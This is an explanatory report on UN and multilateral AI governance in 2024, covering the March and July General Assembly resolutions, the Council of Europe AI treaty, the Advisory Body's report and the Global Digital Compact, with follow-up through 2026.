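# UN and Multilateral AI Governance Efforts in 2024

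## Who could make international rules for AI at the start of 2024

International AI governance is the effort by governments to agree on common principles, rules and institutions for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI). Five texts made 2024 an unusually busy year for this effort. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States in March (the March resolution) and one led by China in July (the July resolution). In May the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, adopted a treaty on AI and human rights (the Convention). In September a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General published a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Three days later the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a political agreement on digital policy that deals in part with AI.

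Only the Convention can create legal duties, and only for those that choose to join it. No body had the job of making AI rules for the whole world. The UN Security Council can bind every member state, but its task is peace and security, and it had adopted no resolution on AI. Governments could pass laws for their own countries, and the European Union (EU) could pass laws for its members. Any other international rules needed the agreement of states.

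### What each kind of text can do

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Article 10 of the UN Charter allows the Assembly to discuss almost any matter and make recommendations on it, and a resolution on AI is one such recommendation. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly (GA)*, the Assembly can bind states only on the UN's regular budget, certain elections, and the admission, suspension and expulsion of members.

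A resolution usually begins as a draft by one government, its main sponsor. Other governments can co-sponsor the draft by signing a form any time before the Assembly adopts it. Co-sponsorship expresses strong support but creates no legal duty. According to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, part of a guide for student simulations of UN meetings, the sponsors discuss the draft with other delegations and decide which changes to accept before they present it for a decision. Leading a resolution is therefore a real advantage, even when the resolution isn't binding, because the lead government chooses the subject and writes the first version.

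The Assembly can then hold a vote, but about 80% of its resolutions pass without one, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Adoption without a vote means that no state asked for one. The 193 governments may still disagree with some clauses, since a delegation can let a text pass and put its reservations on the record. The practice gives each delegation some bargaining power, because a single request for a vote ends the consensus and sponsors will often make concessions to avoid that. But a delegation that holds out too long may provoke a vote that it loses, and the majority can then take the concessions back.

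The UN argues that states are more likely to act on a recommendation adopted by consensus, because they have all accepted its wording. This is plausible, but consensus also favors wording that no state strongly objects to. Governments may therefore adopt a text without a vote either because they share a purpose or because the text requires little of them.

The Compact was negotiated through a different procedure. For a large political agreement of this kind, the Assembly can ask its president to lead the talks. The president appoints ambassadors as facilitators to find wording that all members can accept, so no single government owns the draft. The finished agreement still passes as an Assembly resolution and has no more legal force than any other. Its practical effect comes mostly from its promises of further work, such as new bodies and regular meetings, because the Assembly can keep those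 promises itself through later resolutions.

The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) could only make proposals, which governments were free to adopt, rewrite or ignore. It began work in October 2023 with 39 members, who served in a personal capacity and did not represent governments or employers. In the Advisory Body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the members describe their findings as a "majority consensus" and add that none of them has to endorse every point.

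The parties to a treaty intend to create legal rights and duties. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. The title therefore doesn't determine whether an agreement is a treaty, though it often gives a hint. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, "convention" generally means a formal treaty with many parties, while governments often choose "declaration" to show that they are not taking on obligations.

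States usually join a treaty in two steps:

- **Signature** expresses a state's intention to join. The state is not yet a party, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.
- **Ratification** is the later act by which a state, or the EU where a treaty allows it, agrees to be bound. The interval gives governments time to win approval at home, often from a parliament, and to change their own laws.

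A multilateral treaty typically enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it, and it then binds only the states that have ratified. A treaty can therefore have many signatories and still bind no one. States may also enter reservations, which exclude or change the effect of particular clauses for them, unless the treaty forbids it.

### The Council of Europe and its open treaties

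The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and from the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. European governments founded it in 1949 to promote democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It is based in Strasbourg and includes the European Court of Human Rights, according to the Council of Europe's *Do not get confused*. All 27 EU states are members, as are others such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine.

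The Council of Europe's main legal tool is the treaty. It cannot legislate for its members as the EU can. Governments negotiate a text within the organisation, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopts it and opens it for signature. According to the Council of Europe's *About Treaties*, these conventions exist in law because of the states that sign and ratify them. A member state that does not join a convention has no duties under it.

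States outside Europe can join a Council of Europe treaty in two ways. Those that took part in the drafting may be able to sign as soon as the treaty opens for signature. This mattered for AI because the United States, Canada and Japan were among the participants in the Convention's drafting group, according to the Advisory Body. Other states can normally accede later, which means joining a treaty that others have already negotiated, with the same legal effect as ratification. They need an invitation from the Committee of Ministers and, as a general rule, the unanimous agreement of the existing parties, according to the Council of Europe's *Participation of Non-member States*.

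The organisation is this open because some of the issues it deals with extend beyond Europe. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, has given cybercrime, money laundering and human trafficking as examples. It has also warned that states which do not share the organisation's standards should not be allowed to weaken them. An AI treaty faces the same trade-off, because wider membership is more useful if the new members accept the same duties.

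### What governments had already agreed

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had already adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles, on inclusive growth, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, safety, and accountability. It is a political commitment and is not legally binding. China did not sign, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019). But a month later the leaders of the Group of 20 large economies, including China's, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's.

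UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. It covers data protection, transparency and the environment. UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) described it as banning the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but states apply the Recommendation at their own discretion, so "ban" is too strong a word.

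On 18 October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's own proposal for how governments should manage AI. On 30 October, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) advanced economies welcomed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code for companies and other organisations. It sets out eleven actions for them, including testing models before and after release, publishing their limitations and securing the models against theft.

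On 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 states and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The participants agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries, but set no common rules.

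| Text | Who stood behind it at the time | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, May 2019 | 42 countries: 36 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania | Yes | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | All 193 UNESCO members | No | Yes |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | China, as its author | No | Yes |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU | Yes | No |
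| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes |

The widest of these agreements did not include the United States, home of the leading AI companies, because it was outside UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 as the 194th member, according to PBS's *U.S. formally rejoins UNESCO*, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). The United States and China both attended Bletchley, but Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states there. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, had not yet adopted a text on AI in general.

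### What the main groups wanted

The United States wanted to lead through principles rather than treaty obligations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order called for American leadership in building an international framework for the risks and benefits of AI. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law, describes the March resolution as part of that effort. It also describes a separate American declaration on military AI, which was also non-binding and was backed by 54 countries. Rivalry with China influenced American thinking about UN bodies generally. The Christian Science Monitor's *US rejoins the UNESCO. What's China got to do with it?* (2023) quotes John Bass, a senior State Department official, as saying in March 2023 that the American absence from UNESCO had strengthened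 China.

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which its ambassador sent to the UN for circulation with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023). In it, China claims that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. The text names no country, but these objections fit the limits that the United States had placed on exports of advanced chips to China. China also asks suppliers of AI to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. A UN forum suited China better than the OECD or the G7, because it is not a member of either.

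The EU was further along than either in making binding law. Its AI Act, which won final approval in May 2024, sets duties according to the risk a system poses and bans some uses. In October 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented the G7 code as a voluntary complement to those rules in a statement, *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023). The EU thus had reason to want international texts that fitted its own law. It had no vote in the General Assembly, but its 27 members did, and they also made up more than half of the Council of Europe.

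Developing countries bargain at the UN largely through the Group of 77, a coalition that has grown to more than 130 members and often negotiates together with China. They mainly wanted a say in the rules and practical help with the technology. Most had been left out so far, and the Advisory Body later found that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, belonged to none of seven leading initiatives outside the UN. The practical help they sought, known as capacity-building, covers the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. More than 140 countries backed the July resolution on capacity-building, according to the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review (2024).

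The group was not uniform. Brazil had signed the OECD principles, and Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya all attended the Bletchley summit. The group's members could outvote everyone else in the General Assembly, but a vote could not make richer countries supply money, computing power or training. They therefore had a reason to prefer texts that both the United States and China would accept, and both countries had a reason to court them with offers of help.

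The five texts of 2024 came out of these positions:

| Date | Text | Body | Kind of text | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | March resolution (78/265) | UN General Assembly | Resolution | No |
| 17 May 2024 (adopted); 5 September 2024 (opened for signature) | Convention (CETS 225) | Council of Europe | Treaty | Yes, for parties once in force |
| 1 July 2024 | July resolution (78/311) | UN General Assembly | Resolution | No |
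| 19 September 2024 | *Governing AI for Humanity* | Advisory Body | Expert report | No |
| 22 September 2024 | Compact | UN General Assembly | Negotiated political agreement | No |

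## The American and Chinese resolutions in the General Assembly

The United States was the first government to bring a text on AI in general to the General Assembly. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States chose the Assembly "to have a truly global conversation" about managing the technology (Lederer, 2024, *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is*). The Biden administration was also responding to criticism that earlier AI agreements had left out developing countries, according to the news report *United Nations adopts US led resolution safely develop AI*.

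### How the March resolution came about

The negotiations took a little over three months. American diplomats held more than 40 hours of sessions and considered thousands of suggested edits from about 120 countries. A senior American official acknowledged "lots of heated conversations" but said that the United States had accepted most of the edits from Russia, China and Cuba, according to The National's *UN adopts milestone resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). These details come from American officials, who had an interest in making the talks look inclusive, but China later co-sponsored the text, which suggests that the concessions were real.

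The United States submitted the draft on 11 March 2024, after most of the bargaining was done. Three days later it published a statement of support on behalf of 54 states and the EU, the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, 2024). The 54 states included India, Kenya, Morocco and Singapore, but not China, Russia or Brazil. The draft had more than 60 co-sponsors at that point, 97 on 20 March (FedScoop, *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*), and 123 when the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March.

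China was one of the last to sign. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) called its signature a "rare diplomatic victory" for the United States at the UN. Some developing countries had been involved for much longer. Morocco's ambassador, Omar Hilale, said his country had worked with the United States "from the first day" because AI could help developing countries in many fields.

After the adoption, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice". Adoption without a vote does not show that all of them supported the resolution. The number of co-sponsors, nearly two thirds of the membership, is a better measure of support.

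### What the March resolution asks for

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from the title of President Biden's executive order of October 2023. An American official told reporters that the administration had tried to adapt the order's definitions into a text that other governments could accept. In the resolution's preamble, the phrase describes AI systems that are, among other things, reliable, explainable, protective of privacy and respectful of human rights. It covers their whole life cycle, from pre-design to decommissioning.

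The requests to governments are in the operative clauses, the numbered paragraphs after the preamble. The wording below is from the tabled draft, the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024).

In paragraph 4, the Assembly calls on states to help developing countries gain access to AI. This help includes digital infrastructure, training, research funding, and the use of data and computing power. It also includes the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", which means the technology's owner must consent to the transfer and its conditions. The paragraph contains no sum of money, deadline or list of donors.

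Paragraph 5 is the closest the resolution comes to a prohibition. The Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using any AI system that no one could run without breaking international human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" to human rights. Few systems would meet the first test, because most have some lawful use. The second is broader, but the resolution doesn't define "undue" or name a body to apply the test, so each government judges its own systems. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, names the practices it bans, such as social scoring.

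Paragraph 6 lists 17 measures for making AI safe and trustworthy. Here the Assembly only "encourages" states to act, "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities. Two of the measures concern safety most directly:

- **Testing (6b).** Developers and others should look for vulnerabilities and risks while they design a system and before they deploy it. The methods should be compatible across countries.
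- **Incident reporting (6c).** Users and third parties should be able to report technical vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents after a system's release, so that someone can deal with them.

Neither measure sets a threshold at which a developer should hold back a system or specifies who should receive the reports. The paragraph also covers labels for AI-generated content, copyright, explanations for people affected by automated decisions, and support for workers whose jobs AI may disrupt.

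In paragraph 7, the Assembly urges states to share good practices on data and to make their approaches to "trusted cross-border data flows" more consistent, "where feasible". Viviana Munoz Tellez of the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, questioned how likely such common approaches were when the United States, the EU and China had already adopted their own rules or guidelines (*UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

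The preamble also warns that badly designed or malicious AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, reinforce bias, lead to discrimination, damage the reliability of information and violate privacy and other rights. It adds that such AI could increase "the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors".

The list does not include loss of human control over AI. The resolution mentions human oversight, but as a protection for people affected by automated decisions, for example through review by a person. Munoz Tellez objected that the text does not separate narrow AI tools from far more capable systems that might take control. This describes the text accurately, since its only specific mention of "advanced" systems is in a clause on sharing information about benefits and risks.

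The American government knew about these concerns. Less than five months earlier, it and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. Vice President Kamala Harris referred to "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" in her statement welcoming the March resolution, as quoted in *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy*. The omission probably reflects a bargain with developing countries. The United States wanted their support, and it presented AI safety mainly as a condition for economic and social development.

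### China's resolution in July

China followed with a narrower draft, on AI capacity-building. It held four rounds of consultations with member states, as well as bilateral talks, according to *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) in the state newspaper China Daily. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, presented the draft to the Assembly on behalf of China and 18 other countries, according to Zhang's *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* (2024), also in China Daily. The 18 included Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and Zambia. Only two of them, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had also joined the American statement in March.

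The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 1 July. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, and this time the United States was the one that joined late. Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" and called the two resolutions complementary, because the American one was "more general". Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the US mission to the UN, said the next day that, as a result of the negotiations, the Chinese-led text advanced the approach the United States had set out in March.

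The text of *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024) partly supports this description. It reaffirms the March resolution and repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", but its preamble gives much less attention to risk. The Assembly notes that misuse of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges" without listing them, and again does not mention loss of control. Its main concern is that developing countries will fall further behind.

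Correa (2024), in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, also published by the South Centre, wrongly says that the July resolution calls for strong frameworks against misuse such as cyberattacks. Correa more plausibly warns that unequal resources and conflicting national interests would make the resolution hard to carry out.

The difference is also clear in the human rights clauses. Both resolutions say that states must respect these rights, but only the March resolution includes a call to stop using certain systems.

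Most of the Chinese resolution's operative clauses concern practical help. In paragraph 5, the Assembly encourages developed countries, and those developing countries that can, to offer training, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres and technology transfer. The transfers are again "on mutually agreed terms", and the laboratories and centres are voluntary. The resolution therefore gives developing countries no stronger claim to foreign technology than the March text did.

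Paragraph 12 supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation, although Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. A government could accept the paragraph and still prefer to discuss AI safety elsewhere, for example in the G7.

In its most specific request, in paragraph 15, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on the challenges developing countries face in AI capacity-building and to recommend ways to address them. The report was due at the Assembly's eightieth session, from September 2025 to September 2026. The Secretary-General had to produce it "within existing resources, processes and documents", so the request provided no new money and did not require a separate publication.

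### The clause on a "non-discriminatory business environment"

In paragraph 6 of the July resolution, the Assembly calls on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. This became the most disputed clause in either text, because the United States was limiting China's access to AI technology. It had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 21 June 2024, ten days before the Assembly adopted the resolution, the US Treasury proposed rules on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The rules would ban some investments and require investors to report others, according to Arab News.

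The clause mentions neither investment nor exports, but Fu applied it to the investment rules on the day the resolution was adopted. He said the rules did not foster an inclusive business environment and urged the United States to withdraw them (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). A commentary in Beijing Review went further and contrasted the resolution with "unwarranted export restrictions".

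American officials evidently did not accept that reading, since the United States co-sponsored the resolution and kept its own restrictions. The United States also had a good textual argument, because paragraph 9 of its March draft already contained the same words about a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. The Assembly recognised in that paragraph a need for more collaboration, among companies as well as governments, to create such an environment. The July resolution used the words in a direct call to "the international community", which made them easier to use against a government. But neither text defines discrimination or deals with restrictions that a state justifies on security grounds.

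The two rivals agreed on a sentence without settling their dispute. China gained a phrase it could quote against American policy, but the United States did not have to change that policy.

### Why neither resolution covers military AI

Both resolutions cover only non-military AI. An American official called this a "purposeful choice" for the March resolution, made in the search for consensus. Thomas-Greenfield hoped the talks would be a model for later discussions of military AI, according to UN News (2024). Fu said in July that some countries were considering a separate Assembly resolution on military AI and that China broadly supported the idea.

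In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the technology.

Excluding military uses made agreement easier, but it also left out some of the uses in which a mistake could do the most harm. The boundary is also hard to draw because armed forces and civilians can use the same general-purpose model. Neither resolution explains how its principles apply in that case.

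### The case for a shared baseline

Critics objected that neither text created rules or institutions. The legal note that quoted Harris makes this point about the March resolution and adds that it did not start work on a treaty. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called the July resolution "largely symbolic" and attributed its importance mainly to the rivalry between the United States and China. Munoz Tellez found "important principles and objectives" in the March text but no plan for reaching them, and looked to the talks on the Compact for something more concrete.

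Sullivan described the American government's aim as a "baseline set of principles" with global support, and Harris spoke of a step toward "clear international norms". The government had not promised rules, but a baseline can still be useful. Diplomats can start later negotiations from wording that everyone has already accepted, and critics at home and abroad can hold a government to principles it has publicly endorsed.

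Good evidence supports the first effect. Within four months of the American resolution in March, China had led one that reaffirmed it and used its vocabulary. Without the American resolution, the two governments might have promoted competing definitions of acceptable AI.

The second effect is much more doubtful, because the principles are loose enough to fit very different policies. China co-sponsored a resolution on human rights in AI while its regulators required generative AI to "adhere to the core socialist values". No one was responsible for checking whether this was compatible with paragraph 5, and no state had to report what it had changed. The baseline was a modest success as a guide to later drafting, but it was weak from the start as a restraint on what governments do with AI.

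### What followed

The American commitment did not last. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had supplied the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" that the Assembly adopted less than a year earlier. His administration also seems to have abandoned the view of international institutions behind the March resolution, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In February 2026 the United States voted against the membership of a new UN scientific panel on AI, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

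China kept the position it had taken in July 2024 but also set up its own organisation. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began work in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. About five times as many countries had co-sponsored the July 2024 resolution, although joining an organisation is a much bigger step than co-sponsoring a resolution. At the end of July 2026, Fu said that China would continue to work on AI governance through the UN (China Daily, 2026).

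Agreement was harder to reach in the Assembly. In November 2026 its Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, voted on a Russian draft about the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The draft supported the scientific panel and the UN's meetings on AI governance, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected.

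## The UN advisory body's report and the Global Digital Compact

The Advisory Body published *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024, after less than a year's work. The report first proposed the scientific panel and the UN meetings on AI governance that Russia's draft supported in November 2026. The Secretary-General had chosen the body's members, who came from 33 countries, from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members included James Manyika, a senior Google executive and one of the two chairs, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI.

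### The count of excluded countries

As part of its case for a larger UN role, the Advisory Body tallied which of the 193 UN members had joined each of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the Council of Europe's drafting group, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that cooperates on AI policy), a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration, and a declaration from the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024.

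Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, and 118 had joined none. The 118 consisted of 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group, and one eastern European state. Every state in the Western group, which also includes countries such as Australia and Türkiye, had joined at least one.

The seven countries that joined every initiative in the sample are the members of the G7, and no others could have done so because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The figure of 118 countries that joined none is more informative, but it depends on leaving out the UN's own texts. The Advisory Body acknowledged in a footnote that it had excluded UNESCO's Recommendation and both General Assembly resolutions. If it had included them, almost every country would have taken part in at least one initiative.

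That choice was defensible, because the members wanted to show what the groups outside the UN were missing. The UN's press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), was more misleading, because it stated that 118 countries "are missing entirely" from seven prominent initiatives without mentioning that all seven were outside the UN. The count is good evidence that most developing countries had no seat in the smaller groups, but it doesn't show that they had no say in any international text on AI.

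### What the surveyed experts worried about

The UN technology envoy's office also surveyed AI experts for the Advisory Body in May 2024, asking how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries, and almost exactly half were nationals of the Western group. Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned. African respondents were the most worried, averaging 4.26 on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), and Asia-Pacific respondents were the least worried, averaging 3.79.

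| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Harm to workers | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
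| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

Loss of control ranked near the bottom of the list, though experts from outside the West rated it higher than Western experts did. One in six of the experts who were very concerned about unintended harms expected AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025.

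The survey's organisers drew up the invitation list from the UN's own networks and added people whom early respondents recommended, so the sample may not represent AI experts in general. The 18 months the survey asked about ended in November 2025, so the low score for loss of control is not a forecast for later, more capable systems.

### Seven proposals, but no agency

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. Governments first responded three days later, in the Compact. The General Assembly then set up the first two of the proposed bodies in August 2025, through resolution 79/325.

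| What the Advisory Body proposed | What governments agreed in the Compact | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific panel with annual reports, quarterly digests and reports on emerging risks | To establish a panel | The Scientific Panel, with 40 members |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | To start a dialogue | The Global Dialogue, held once a year |
| A standards exchange, with a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI | To call on standards organisations to work together | Resolution 79/325 created no exchange |
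| A network of centres offering training, computing power and data | To use existing UN mechanisms and encourage partnerships | Resolution 79/325 created no network |
| A global fund for AI | To ask the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options | Resolution 79/325 created no fund |
| A global framework for AI training data | To cooperate on better data sets | Resolution 79/325 created no framework |
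| A small AI office in the UN Secretariat | To ask the Secretary-General to propose a digital office | The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which is not only for AI |

None of the seven bodies would have had power over a government or a company. The Advisory Body's terms of reference had invited it to make detailed recommendations for an international AI agency. Its members decided against this because their consultations had not produced a convincing case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce. They also found that governments had little interest in "an expensive new organization", and they wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

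The members also doubted that the best-known model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, would work for AI. The agency helps states use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes in return for guarantees, backed by inspections, that they will not turn it into weapons. This is possible because nuclear weapons are expensive to build, difficult to hide, and need specific materials, much of which governments control. The members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor difficult to hide, and noted that companies as well as states hold the most powerful AI. This argument is weaker for the most advanced AI models, which the members observed in a footnote were becoming more expensive and were "arguably the most important to control".

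Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that had supported the Advisory Body's work, was disappointed. In *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), it described the result as closer to a "plug-in" proposal than to the ambitious plan promised in the interim report of December 2023. It argued that the Advisory Body should have worked out which functions the world needed and then designed institutions to perform them, but had instead filled gaps in the existing patchwork. It warned that the new bodies might become irrelevant in a crowded field. The organisation wanted the UN to build its ability to monitor risks and harmonise standards before working on wider access to AI.

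It also objected that a single office, probably in New York, would centralise too much and might be less open to civil society groups, which could use many different forums under the existing system. This concern is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the first criticism, because a UN body strong enough to coordinate everyone else's rules would also have to be fairly central.

The Advisory Body had anticipated the charge of weakness. If risks became more serious and more concentrated, its members wrote, governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. They suggested several possible triggers:

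- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the release of systems that no one can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024.

The advisory body's members admitted that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear. They argued that regular scientific assessments and policy talks would give early warning. The plan is coherent, but it depends on governments acting quickly once warned. The members did not assign anyone to decide whether a trigger had been reached, and they left any decision to start work on an agency to UN member states.

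### How the Compact passed

Ambassadors from Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact. In July 2024 they tried to settle the text through a silence procedure. Under this procedure, the DNS Research Federation explains, the facilitators circulate a draft that counts as agreed unless a state objects before the deadline. An objection "breaks silence" and reopens only the disputed passages.

Several states broke silence on the third revision, formally objecting to it by the 16 July deadline. Civil society groups had trouble following the dispute because this version, unlike earlier ones, was not public, according to Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that more than ten states broke silence before the September summit. The foundation, which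 is close to Germany's liberal party, names cross-border data flows and military uses of technology as points of conflict. It also found that the wording on human rights became vaguer from the first draft to the last.

World leaders met in New York on 22 September for the Summit of the Future, where they were to adopt the Compact as part of the broader Pact for the Future. *Summary of the Summit of the Future and the SDG Moment* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) reports that the Assembly's president released the final drafts only on the eve of the summit.

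At the opening, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact, with the support of Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria. It would have barred the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a phrase from the UN Charter. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China's. Sudan joined the amendment's six backers in voting against the motion. The Assembly therefore never voted on the amendment, and adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

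Russia then distanced itself from the consensus on both texts, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The Russian delegate's main objections concerned disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations in the UN's human rights work, not AI.

Secretary-General António Guterres told the summit that the Pact contained the first "truly universal agreement" on AI governance, which was an exaggeration given Russia's statement. The Assembly had also adopted two resolutions on AI in the preceding six months, by the same method and with the same legal force, so what the Pact added was a promise to build institutions.

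### The Compact's promises on AI

Governments agreed to establish a scientific panel for "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" and to start a dialogue "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", according to *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Governments left the rules for both to later negotiations.

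The other AI commitments are mostly general. Governments promised to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems, and to carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities". They also asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the proposed fund into account.

Two weeks later, governments explained how they understood these promises in a UN General Assembly debate, recorded in *18th plenary meeting* (2024). The American delegate said that the Pact and its annexes created no rights or obligations under international law. The EU called the global fund "only one potential option". China wanted the UN to keep the leading role in AI governance and to promote universally recognised rules. The two bodies could suit all three because they needed little money and no new legal duties, but the fund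 needed donors, and the EU was already hesitating.

### From promise to resolution

Member states began consultations on the two bodies in January 2025 and had reached a fifth reading of the draft by 12 May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August. The Group of 77 and China said they had shown "considerable flexibility" but insisted on capacity-building and a real voice for developing countries. The EU welcomed the consensus as "a strong signal" that the UN remained relevant. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

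The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives both bodies narrower tasks than the Advisory Body proposed. The Scientific Panel issues one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can also issue thematic briefs. The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, not twice as proposed. Neither body deals with military AI, although states' use of AI in armed conflict was the second most common concern in the 2024 survey.

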